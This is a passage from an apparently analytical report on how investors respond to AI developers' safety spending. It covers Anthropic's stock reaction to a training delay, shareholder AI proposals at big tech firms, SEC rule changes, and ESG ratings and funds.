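Amodei's November 30 essay is a much better test. In it he said that Anthropic would extend its six-week training delay if its security and alignment work was not ready by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that no safety or security incident had forced the delay. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches.

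Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. A hundred people is a large number compared with the 373 full-time safety workers counted at four developers combined, as described earlier, though it is only about 2 percent of Anthropic's workforce. The transfer also takes people away from building the next model, which neither the Pentagon dispute nor the limited release of Mythos did, so investors who object to that kind of safety spending had good reason to sell.

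The shares instead rose 15.86 percent, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). With the index as the prediction, the abnormal return was

15.86 − 1.45 ≈ +14.4 percent

If Anthropic's stock usually moves three times as much as the index, its predicted return was 4.35 percent and its abnormal return was still about +11.5 percent.

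Most of the rise came after investors could have read the news. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay around the time the market opened. The shares opened at $96.63, about 5 percent above the previous close, and gained another 10 percent during the day.

It would be easy to conclude that investors rewarded Anthropic for its caution, but at least four other things could explain the rise.

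- Investors were expecting a major cybersecurity announcement. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary, cites a New York Post report that they thought Anthropic had found a way to break a powerful form of encryption. The record price on December 3 also came amid news about cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).
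- The shares were already recovering. They had gained about 11 percent in the previous session, before the essay appeared.
- Part of the news was old. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, so buyers at the listing had probably allowed for some of the cost.
- Amodei also asked Congress to slow down the whole industry, which could be worth more to the leading developer than six weeks of lost time.

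AI stocks fell in September when Amodei first called for a slowdown (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). Anthropic was not yet listed, so the losses fell on other companies. Suppliers of chips and data centers would lose orders if every developer slowed down, yet Nvidia rose 1.4 percent on November 30. Investors may by then have thought a law requiring a slowdown was unlikely, or the September fall may have had other causes.

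### Why a few weeks of trading prove little

Anthropic had traded for only six days before November 30, far too few to estimate β, and its price was very volatile. Suppose its daily return, excluding market-wide moves, had a standard deviation (a measure of the typical swing) of 8 percent. Researchers usually treat a one-day abnormal return as significant only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation, which here would be 16 percent. By that test, even the jump on November 30 could be chance.

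A penalty would be just as hard to detect. Anthropic was worth about $1.7 trillion before that day's trading, so investors would have had to take off

0.16 × $1.7 trillion ≈ $270 billion

before anyone could be confident of it. The earlier estimate of what a six-week delay costs was $1.5 billion, about 180 times less. Investors could have subtracted the full cost of the delay from the price, and nobody would have noticed.

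Averaging over many announcements would help. With n separate announcements, the typical error in the average shrinks to 8/√n percent. To detect an average penalty of 1 percent, researchers would need

2 × 8/√n = 1, so n = 256 announcements

If the daily swing fell to 2 percent, as it might for a mature company, 16 announcements would be enough. Anthropic could make that many within a few years.

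The sell-off in AI shares makes the early record even harder to interpret. Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value in November, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. Anthropic listed during the sell-off, and investors treated it as a stand-in for the whole AI industry, so the first falls in its share price probably reflect their view of AI spending in general much more than their view of its alignment budget.

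Index funds add another distortion because, as with SpaceX, they do not choose what they buy. The research firm Intropic estimates that they could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, presumably of those available to the public. The public offering covered only about 6 percent of the company, so fairly little forced buying can move the price a lot. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggested that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push the price up further, and traders who expect this can buy early. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that most institutions would in effect own a bit of every big AI company, which also leaves little room for judging one developer's safety policy.

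### What analysts made of the delay

Analysts' notes to clients are more useful here than the share price, because an analyst can comment on the delay separately from everything else. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush expected no "material impacts" on revenue. He thought investors had already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's history, but warned that longer ones could change his view.

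In his note, Arounian came close to saying plainly that he tolerated the delay. He gave Anthropic no credit for being careful and did not ask it to hurry. He accepted the delay because he expected it to cost little, a reason that would no longer hold if it became expensive.

Other analysts liked the company for commercial reasons. Rob Oliver of Baird recommended the shares that week, citing Anthropic's popularity with business customers and the rapid adoption of its models. At least a dozen analysts rated the stock a buy, three were neutral and none advised selling. These ratings are at most mild evidence that the delay didn't alarm analysts, since they seldom recommend selling a newly listed company. But if it had alarmed them, some would probably have lowered their ratings.

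### Amodei's remarks in December

A few days later Amodei spoke again about slowing AI, saying he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He also warned against the United States stopping alone (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He doubted that a global agreement would last. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls.

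Amodei's remarks about a freeze that would stop every developer at once caused some unease about Anthropic's stock, according to the German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). They appeared in the press before trading began on Monday, December 7, and there is no reliable figure yet for the market's response. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because shareholders could oppose a freeze for shrinking the whole industry and still be content for Anthropic to spend more on alignment.

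Amodei had also said little that was new. In his November essay, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the conditions he set for a pause in December make one that would end Anthropic's lead almost as unlikely.

Investors who bought shares in November accepted that Anthropic might put safety first, and the company has since told them it is doing so. Some launches have slipped and training is behind schedule, which has probably reduced revenue a little, but no fall in the share price can be traced to it. Investors' reaction in January will be more informative if Anthropic extends the delay and a competitor releases a better model in the meantime. Anthropic's caution would then be losing it market share, and Arounian has already said that a longer delay could change his forecast.

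## Shareholder votes on AI at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic has not yet held an annual meeting as a listed company, but shareholders of Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have voted on AI for several years. Unlike a share price, a vote measures shareholders' views on a single subject. However, none of the AI proposals on the latest ballots dealt with long-term alignment research or the size of a safety budget.

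### How a proposal gets onto the ballot

A shareholder proposal is a short resolution that an investor asks a company to put to a vote at its annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to print qualifying proposals in the proxy statement, the document they send to voting shareholders before the meeting. An investor can file a proposal after holding at least $2,000 of shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, so investors with small stakes, such as a religious order, can file at companies worth trillions of dollars.

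The rule lists 13 grounds on which a company can exclude a proposal. One covers proposals about ordinary business, including those that try to micromanage the company. A proposal that Google spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment research would very probably be excluded on this ground, while a request for a report on the risks of AI is more likely to reach a vote. This may partly explain why filers ask for reports and not budgets. A company can also exclude a proposal if earlier proposals on the same subject won too little support. If shareholders have voted on the subject twice within five years, the most recent proposal must have won at least 15 percent of the vote.

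Most proposals are advisory because state law generally leaves the running of a company to its directors. A resolution ordering directors to act would usually be improper, so filers make requests, which the board can decline even if a majority votes for them. Boards still dislike ignoring a large vote, because unhappy shareholders can vote against directors the following year.

### What the founders' votes do to the results

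The threat of a shareholder vote is weak at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders' Class B shares carry ten votes each. At Alphabet, Class B makes up 6.9 percent of the shares and 58.9 percent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone control 52.7 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent at Meta. Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling founder.

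Meta's results allow a reasonable estimate of what everyone else wanted. On May 27, 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal for a report about the data Meta uses to train its AI. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 503,719,383 votes for and 4,446,931,952 against, which is 10.2 percent in favor. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a newsletter post, puts Zuckerberg's votes at 3,418,879,127. If he cast them all against the proposal, as the board recommended, the other shareholders cast

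4,446,931,952 − 3,418,879,127 = 1,028,052,825 votes against

and their support was

503,719,383 / (503,719,383 + 1,028,052,825) ≈ 32.9 percent

If all of those other shareholders had voted for the report, it would still have received only 31 percent of the total and failed.

The same adjustment is less certain at Alphabet. The published estimate is that about 38 percent of votes supported a nearly identical proposal once every Class B vote is removed, but some Class B votes belong to people other than the founders, Page and Brin. Removing only the founders' votes lowers the estimate to about 31 percent, so the Alphabet estimates in the table are at the high end.

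The table covers the 2026 meetings of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon and Microsoft's December 2025 meeting. It combines the sources above with Microsoft (2025) and Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), a review by one of the two main proxy advisers, which advise investors on how to vote. Percentages exclude abstentions. The lead filer, where known, is in parentheses.

| Company | Request | In favor | Estimate without founders' votes |
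|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on AI training data (National Legal and Policy Center) | 12.3% | 38% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation (Vancity Investment Management) | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy (Trillium) | 7.4% | 23% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight (SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan) | 3.7% | 12% |
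| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI (Inspire Investing) | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta | Report on AI training data (National Legal and Policy Center) | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta | Report on climate goals and AI energy use | 6.9% | 22% |
| Meta | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Amazon | Report on climate goals and AI energy use | 18.4% | Not needed |
| Amazon | Create a worker-oriented advisory council on AI | 0.001% | Not needed |
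| Microsoft | Report on human rights checks, including military use (60 filers) | 26.3% | Not needed |
| Microsoft | Report on AI training data | 13.4% | Not needed |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | Not needed |
| Microsoft | Report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% | Not needed |

All of these proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Those votes guaranteed defeat at Alphabet and Meta, but most other shareholders also voted no.

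The extra votes may matter more for which proposals can return to the ballot. The training-data proposal has now been voted on at least twice at both companies without reaching 15 percent, although it easily cleared that threshold among the other shareholders. Either company could therefore leave it off the ballot in 2027.

### Falling support since 2024

Misinformation was the main subject of the votes in 2024. That spring, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on whether the companies should report on how people use generative AI to create and spread it (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). In December, Microsoft's shareholders rejected three proposals on the risks of AI and another on military uses of the company's technology, according to GeekWire.

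Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won average support of 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. The decline from 2025 to 2026 is weak evidence that opinions changed, because support for repeated proposals changed little. Support for the training-data report slipped from 12.4 to 12.3 percent at Alphabet and rose from 9.9 to 10.2 percent at Meta. Support for the climate report at Amazon fell from 20.1 to 18.4 percent. The average fell partly because the 2026 ballots included requests that received very little support, such as those for a water report at Alphabet and an advisory council at Amazon.

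The earlier and larger decline is harder to explain. It coincided with a general retreat by large investors from environmental and social proposals. Companies were also publishing more about how they govern AI, which weakened the case for another report. Still, a 2025 proposal that Alphabet commission an independent study of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights received 14.3 percent support, according to the responsible-investment network PRI. That was more than any AI proposal at Alphabet received a year later.

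### What the filers wanted to know

The ten proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon in 2026 were mostly about harms that AI is already causing or could cause soon. Four concerned energy, climate or water, and two concerned training data. The other four dealt with misinformation, chatbot users' privacy, board oversight and workers. Microsoft's four proposals covered human rights, military use, censorship and oil production. None of the 14 proposals addressed catastrophic accidents or losing control of a model.

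The request for formal oversight at Alphabet came closest to addressing spending on safety. A board committee responsible for AI could ask Google DeepMind how much it spends on alignment research and whether that is enough. But the request's text, given in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, concentrates on risks to the human rights of users and others. Although the request was for a change to a committee's charter and not for more researchers, it received much less support than the requests for reports on training data and misinformation.

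The filers' own interests explain many of these subjects. Religious investors have long filed proposals on human rights, and climate funds have extended an old campaign to data centers. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, filed the training-data proposals at Alphabet and Meta. SOC Investment Group, which later asked banks to delay Anthropic's listing over safety, used its proposal at Alphabet in June to ask about US immigration policy.

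The training-data proposal probably did best among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta because it concerns their money as well as the public. It asked the companies to assess the risks that improper use of other people's data poses to their "operations and finances, and to public welfare". AI companies face many lawsuits over copyrighted training data, and Anthropic settled one group of claims for $1.5 billion. An investor who cares only about the share price could want this report, so the proposal most resembles spending on protection against liability.

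No proposal asked any of these companies to spend less on safety. The closest was a request that Microsoft report on censorship, which concerned generative AI's bias against religious or political views. A company that took such complaints seriously might loosen some of its filters. The proposal received less than 1 percent of the vote, so there was no sign of organized shareholder opposition to safeguards.

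### The boards' case and the filers' replies

The boards opposed all of these proposals, mostly arguing that their companies already do what the filers want. Alphabet's directors replied that their AI principles and data rules already cover misinformation and training data. They answered the request for formal oversight by pointing to their own technical expertise and to a Risk and Compliance Committee they created in October 2025. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta said they already publish enough about climate.

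Trillium's Andrea Ranger replied that AI companies could undermine their climate commitments just when long-term discipline matters most, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). The request was for a plan to meet earlier climate commitments while data centers use far more power. A company can publish a lot of information about its emissions without providing such a plan.

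The filers at Microsoft had a better reply because they could point to a failure. Microsoft's first review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. A second review, which followed press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that Microsoft's checks respond to publicity instead of finding misuse in advance. It also criticizes the summary Microsoft published in June 2026 for not explaining the investigators' methods or saying whether the data had been used to choose targets in Gaza.

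Shareholders can hardly judge a safeguard if they do not know what it would catch. Microsoft could answer the filers that no supplier can see everything its customers do, but that limit makes their question more useful.

The proposal returns at Microsoft's next meeting, on December 8, 2026. Its 56 filers hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. A nun whose congregation co-filed it says that 56 percent of investors other than insiders supported a similar request at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. If that figure is right, a majority of outside shareholders will sometimes back a demand for scrutiny of military technology.

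Some of the opposition in 2025 had nothing to do with AI. JLens (2025), an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, urged investors to reject the human rights proposal because it saw the proposal as part of a campaign to boycott Israel. Similarly, some of the proposal's supporters may have cared about the war in Gaza and had no view on AI safety.

### How the big funds and proxy advisers decided

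Companies publish the total votes on each proposal but not who cast them. The totals still limit how the largest managers can have voted. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside shareholder of Alphabet, held about 2.5 percent of the voting power, or 355 million votes. The water proposal received 185 million votes, so BlackRock can't have voted all of its shares for it. The proposal on AI oversight received 461 million, so at most one manager of BlackRock's size can have voted all of its shares for it. The proposal for a training-data report received 1.5 billion, so several large managers may have supported it.

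The vote totals don't show how Vanguard, State Street or Norway's sovereign fund voted on most of these proposals. PRI lists three smaller European managers, Comgest, Kutxabank Gestion and Anima, as having declared in advance that they would support an AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026.

Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It suggests some shareholders rejected formal AI oversight at Alphabet because audit committees are already overloaded. This is a plausible reading from a firm that advises many of the voters, but the firm infers their reasons from the vote results. The review omits the firm's recommendations on these proposals.

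If Glass Lewis is right, many shareholders who voted no are content to let directors decide how to manage AI. They may want more safety work but doubt that another report would produce it.

Alphabet's outside shareholders opposed the board in large numbers on other subjects, so general deference cannot fully explain why only about 12 percent did so on AI oversight the same day. Excluding Class B votes, an estimated 96 percent supported giving every share equal voting rights, and only 41 percent approved of executives' pay. Investors had an obvious interest in both issues.

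A yes vote is also weak evidence that shareholders would pay for safety. A report costs a company of Alphabet's size very little, and the training-data proposal called for one "at reasonable cost". An investor who supports it may want information before deciding whether the company should spend more, less or the same. Even a vote to spend $1 billion a year on alignment research might reveal little, since that would have been less than 1 percent of Alphabet's 2025 net income of $132 billion.

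### The SEC withdraws

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the SEC's staff first whether it agreed, and both the company and the shareholder normally accepted the answer. On November 17, 2025, the staff announced that it would stop answering most of these requests for the 2026 season, citing the long government shutdown and a backlog of other work. A company that declared it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion could still get a letter saying that the staff would not object, but the staff did not check whether the declaration was true.

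In August 2026 the SEC staff stopped sending those letters too. Keel, May and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Jones Day, explain in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that a company planning to exclude a proposal must still give the SEC and the filer its reasons at least 80 days before filing its final proxy statement. A filer who disagrees can go to court, publicize the dispute or ask other shareholders to oppose the directors. Six filers sued during the 2026 season.

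The change had little visible effect on AI proposals at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet sent one exclusion notice, as it had the year before, and Meta sent none. The number of AI proposals at the three companies that meet in spring reached a record ten.

Amazon's ballot changed more. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The SEC's staff agreed that it could exclude five, filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Some of those seven might have concerned AI, and the staff might have agreed with Amazon about many of them, so the number of AI votes that shareholders lost is unknown.

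The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the season had not produced the chaos many had feared. According to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (2026), he said companies had excluded proposals at about the usual rate and proxy advisers had not penalized most of the companies that did so. Exclusion would have been riskier for boards if the advisers had recommended votes against directors more often.

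Proxy advisers were under political pressure. An executive order of December 11, 2025 dealt mainly with them, and also asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental, social and governance proposals (*Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, 2026). Support for AI proposals had already fallen by more than half between 2024 and the spring of 2025, so neither the order nor the SEC's withdrawal can explain most of the decline.

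On September 16, 2026, the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and has held back the development of state law. State law and each company's own rules would then determine which proposals appear on the ballot. Investors who petitioned to keep the rule call it a cornerstone of corporate governance. Webb and Gambetta (2026) report in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that others expect states to compete for companies by restricting shareholders' rights, though a lawsuit could delay the change. The rule was still in force on December 1, when McRitchie (2026) published *Lobby Day*, which gives talking points for lobbying Congress.

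Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC decides, as Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*. The agreement settled a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that has asked Oracle and Procter & Gamble for the same commitment, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Religious and labor investors also depend on the right to file.

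Without such a promise, a filer might still be able to present a proposal in person at the meeting, but most shareholders vote in advance. In 2023 an Alphabet investor presented a proposal on executives' stock awards that was not in the proxy statement. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 8,959 votes for it and 12.8 billion against. The proposal for an AI advisory council at Amazon, which received 0.001 percent, seems to have been presented the same way. If so, the result is almost no evidence of what Amazon's shareholders think of AI.

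## Why ESG investing has had little effect on frontier AI

Many of the investors who file AI proposals practice ESG investing, which means they choose or vote shares partly by environmental, social and governance criteria. *Global Sustainable Fund Flows* (Lamont, Stankiewicz et al., 2026) estimates that funds advertising such criteria held about $3.73 trillion in June 2026. That is roughly two and a half times Anthropic's value at its offer price, but no ESG fund is known to have changed how much a frontier developer spends on safety.

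### How a fund could reach a safety budget

The bluntest tool ESG funds have is to exclude companies, as they have long done with tobacco and weapons makers. A fund can also hold more of the companies that a rating agency scores well and less of the others. Both methods work through the share price. If enough investors avoid a company, it has to sell new shares for less, which raises its cost of capital.

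ESG funds are too small to move a price far. Suppose the world's listed shares are worth $130 trillion. Sustainable funds could own at most

$3.73 trillion / $130 trillion ≈ 2.9 percent

of them, and less in practice because some of their money is in bonds. If every one of these funds refused a developer's shares, other investors would have to hold only about 3 percent more of the company than before. Even a small discount can be expensive, though. One percent off the price would have cost Anthropic about $0.9 billion at its public offering. The threat might have carried some weight if the funds had agreed beforehand on what safety spending they wanted, but there is no sign that any of them did.

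Fund managers also talk to companies privately, which may have had effects that outsiders cannot see. But ESG funds had little chance to hold such talks with the leading independent developers. Most sustainable investors buy only listed shares, as Ellmen notes in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (2026), so they could not invest in these developers before the listings of 2026.

Three American foundations invested earlier, in 2024. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for 250,000 Anthropic shares because they thought the company's mission matched their own. Ellmen cites a report that the shares have since risen about 50-fold in value. That would make them worth about $375 million, or 0.04 percent of Anthropic's May valuation, far too small a stake to influence the company's budget. Omidyar and Nathan Cummings, possibly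 still shareholders, later joined the court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions.

Sustainable Views' *Anthropic and Washington* describes an analysis that found more than 180 pension funds invested in companies developing high-risk AI systems. Where the companies were private, the funds probably invested mostly through venture capital firms, which choose the companies and deal with their managers. An ESG policy written for publicly traded shares gives a pension fund very little say over those investments.

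### What an ESG rating measures

Sustainalytics, a rating agency that Morningstar owns, gives companies a risk score, with higher scores meaning more risk. Scores from 10 to 20 are low risk, 30 to 40 high, and above 40 severe. Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* defines high risk as a high risk of "material financial impacts" on the company's value. Harm to other people therefore affects the score only to the extent that it is likely to cost the company money.

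Sustainalytics rates companies on issues chosen from a list of 22 that it expects to affect companies' value in a fairly predictable way, and the list includes neither alignment nor catastrophic AI risk. For AI companies, Morningstar's *Beware of the ESG risks in these 8 AI companies* singles out business ethics, carbon from a company's own operations, data privacy and security, and product governance. Alignment can enter through product governance, which covers harm from a company's products. But the method relies on predictable effects, so it is poorly suited to a kind of accident that has never happened.

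Sustainalytics gave Microsoft an ESG risk score of 14.2 in April 2025, which it classed as low risk and ranked 59th of 1,111 companies in the industry. Microsoft had by then put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, but the score covers the whole company, including its ordinary software. Morningstar lists Microsoft among its three best AI opportunities in an article that combines ratings of this kind with share valuations.

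Sustainalytics rated Anthropic high risk shortly before its listing, mainly because of product governance, data privacy and cybersecurity, and business ethics, as Lupu explains in *Sustainalytics* (2026). Business ethics weighed heavily because several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and competitors. Morningstar estimates that nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's $819 billion in computing commitments is with companies with their own AI ambitions. Lupu credits Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its board committee on safety and risk, and its safety disclosures, but finds less information about how it manages conflicts of interest and intellectual property.

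A careful developer can score badly because the rating starts with a company's exposure to risk and subtracts only the part that management has dealt with. Suppose a frontier developer has 60 points of exposure and manages 40 percent of it, while an ordinary software company has 30 points and manages half:

Developer: 60 × (1 − 0.40) = 36, high risk

Software company: 30 × (1 − 0.50) = 15, low risk

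Suppose that 15 of the developer's 60 points concern model safety, and that an expensive alignment program raises the managed share of those points from 40 to 60 percent. The score falls by 15 × 0.20 = 3 points, to 33, which is still high risk, so a fund that sorts companies by band would treat the developer the same as before.

Ratings designed around AI safety rank companies differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives Anthropic 48 percent, OpenAI 38, xAI 23, Google DeepMind 16 and Meta 15. The criteria include whether a company has rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, on which Anthropic scored 75 percent, and whether it has a management-level risk committee, on which Anthropic scored zero. These criteria are closer to what a safety-minded investor would want to know, although they cover procedures rather than budgets.

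Another large rating agency, MSCI, compares each company with others in its industry and also focuses on financial effects. MSCI says research has found its ratings to be among the least correlated with other agencies' ratings. A developer that wanted to please ESG funds would therefore get inconsistent advice about what to improve.

As far as is known, no rating agency or ESG fund has publicly taken a new position on Anthropic since the listing. The Sustainalytics rating dates from just before it, as do the concerns about the company's business model and finances that Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*. The day after the listing, *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) discussed the gas that will power the company's data centers. ESG investors are familiar with climate issues and may well press Anthropic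 on them before they ask about alignment.

### Why ESG funds own so much technology

ESG funds have built up large technology holdings since the early 2000s. Ellmen explains that managers saw technology companies as having well-paid staff, good relations with local communities and, until recently, few climate problems. Software companies also emit little carbon for each dollar they earn, so a fund that sells oil shares and buys Microsoft immediately looks greener.

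Leaving technology out would also be risky for a fund manager. Suppose technology makes up a third of an index and gains 30 percent in a year, while everything else gains 5 percent. The index gains

1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × 5 ≈ 13.3 percent

and a fund without technology gains 5. A manager who trails by eight points in one year will lose clients, whatever the reason.

AI's demand for electricity is making the carbon argument harder to sustain. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality*, Sustainalytics expects the big companies to keep relying on renewable energy certificates, which let a buyer claim clean power that someone else generated. Ellmen cites polls in which the share of Americans opposed to a nearby data center rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 75 percent a year later. He attributes the backlash to the centers' use of electricity, gas and water and, more fundamentally, to public suspicion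 of the AI industry. An ESG fund could respond to the concerns about resources without asking about alignment.

### Money out, money in, and the campaign against ESG

The table shows how much money investors put into or withdrew from sustainable funds worldwide. It combines figures from Lamont and colleagues with those in IFA Magazine's *Morningstar*.

| Period | Net flow |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $38 billion in |
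| 2025 | $84 billion out |
| January to March 2026 | $0.8 billion in |
| April to June 2026 (without China) | $3.7 billion in |

The 2025 figure exaggerates the retreat, because much of the roughly $82 billion withdrawn in the second half of the year belonged to large British institutions that were moving it into their own ESG portfolios. The 2026 recovery is small, at about 0.1 percent of assets in the second quarter. Sustainable funds earned more than traditional ones in the first half of 2026, according to Morgan Stanley's *Sustainable Funds Outperformed Traditional Peers in First Half 2026* (2026). It puts sustainable funds' assets at $4.24 trillion, while Morningstar's estimate is $3.73 trillion.

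Some of the new money was a bet on AI. American sustainable funds took in nearly $3 billion in the second quarter, their first net inflow in 14 quarters. One fund that invests in electricity grids took in $3.1 billion, so the others together had a small net outflow. Lamont and colleagues link that fund's popularity to the power that AI data centers need. In Europe, a semiconductor fund that screens its holdings took in $1.7 billion, while a climate fund had an outflow of $2.7 billion. Investors who buy a sustainable fund because AI is growing quickly are unlikely to want the fund to slow AI down.

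European rules also recognize a much broader class, Article 8 funds, which promote environmental or social characteristics. These took in €41.9 billion in the third quarter, about half as much as in the second, according to Investment Week's *SFDR Article 8 inflows halve as investors take ‘more nuanced approach’* (2026). The stricter Article 9 funds had net outflows again.

ESG investing has become a political target in the United States. Texas passed a law in 2021 requiring state funds to sell their shares in financial companies that boycott the energy industry. Florida told its public funds in 2023 to consider only financial factors. In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to limit production. Two months later, BlackRock left an alliance of asset managers committed to net-zero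 emissions. The federal government followed with the December 2025 executive order on proxy advisers.

Morningstar's *Sustainable Fund Flows Turn Positive in Q1 2026* lists political opposition as one obstacle for these funds, along with changing regulation and mixed performance. Nobody has separated the effects of the three. The political opposition was mostly about climate and diversity, but a fund manager that eleven states have sued over coal has good reason to be careful about asking any company to give up profit.

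### What investors say they want from AI companies

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its view of responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be transparent about their AI systems and able to explain them, and managers to identify and control the risks. These expectations concern how a company makes decisions, not how much it spends, so a developer could meet all of them with a small alignment team.

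Investors who sign the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment make broad promises to consider ESG issues, act as active owners and seek appropriate disclosure. The principles date from 2006 and do not mention AI. Signatories manage at least $59 trillion, more than enough to have passed any of the AI shareholder proposals at Microsoft or Amazon, but signing does not commit them to vote for such proposals.

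Some academics have tried to give investors more tools for assessing AI. The Oxford Smith School's *Silicon Boundaries* offers fifteen questions about how AI should develop and turns an investor's answers into a draft statement of beliefs. Its framework lists 45 limits beyond which AI could destabilize society. Caldecott and Jakob Thomä applied the framework to Anthropic shortly before the company's listing (*What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?*, Caldecott 2026). They found that Anthropic's business bears directly on 20 of the limits. It may ease the pressure on four and add to it on eight, and its effect on the other eight appears mixed.

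Caldecott credits Anthropic for its military restrictions and outside evaluators but faults its enormous computing commitments, which give it a reason to fill that capacity. His clearest request is that investors press Anthropic for figures on its energy, emissions and water use, which it does not publish. A gas-powered campus in West Virginia, reportedly for Anthropic's use, could emit about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year under its proposed permit. Chakravorti goes further and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus, because the first covers only the risks to investors.

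### The case that markets could do more

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that if investors could compare developers' safety work, they might pay for it even if they cared only about their own returns. The paper proposes using insurance, auditing, purchasing rules and investors' own research to make risky AI more expensive to finance and sell. All four need comparable information, so it also proposes standard disclosures, including a quarterly breakdown of computing costs that shows safety work separately. Investors could then track this spending over time, whereas Anthropic's estimate covers a single week.

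The paper describes an investor's reasoning with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain it is, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose two developers each have an expected value of $100 billion and λ is 0.5. If σ is $60 billion for the first and $40 billion for the second, they are worth $70 billion and $80 billion to this investor. The first developer's owners would therefore gain from safety work that reduced its σ to $40 billion, as long as the work cost less than $10 billion.

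Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) includes only the investor's own returns, so the formula leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone makes the company pay for it. They also think that λ falls when a technology is fashionable, so investors may care least about AI risk just when developers are raising the most money. In their model, poor information can make investors either too cautious or too bold, so better disclosure would not always lower the price of a risky company.

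The paper's example of investors improving safety is BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP paid $65 billion in cleanup and legal costs and lost 55 percent of its market value, and investors then demanded fuller disclosure and better safety rules. But this pressure came after the accident, which would be too late for the AI disasters that worry alignment researchers most. Some of the changes at BP also did not last. The paper mentions the $5 billion a year that BP put into renewable energy, but in February 2025, with the activist fund Elliott among its shareholders, BP cut its planned spending on such projects by more than that.

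The paper's most striking number concerns money for safety research. It adds up $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in sovereign funds and $12 trillion in US pension funds:

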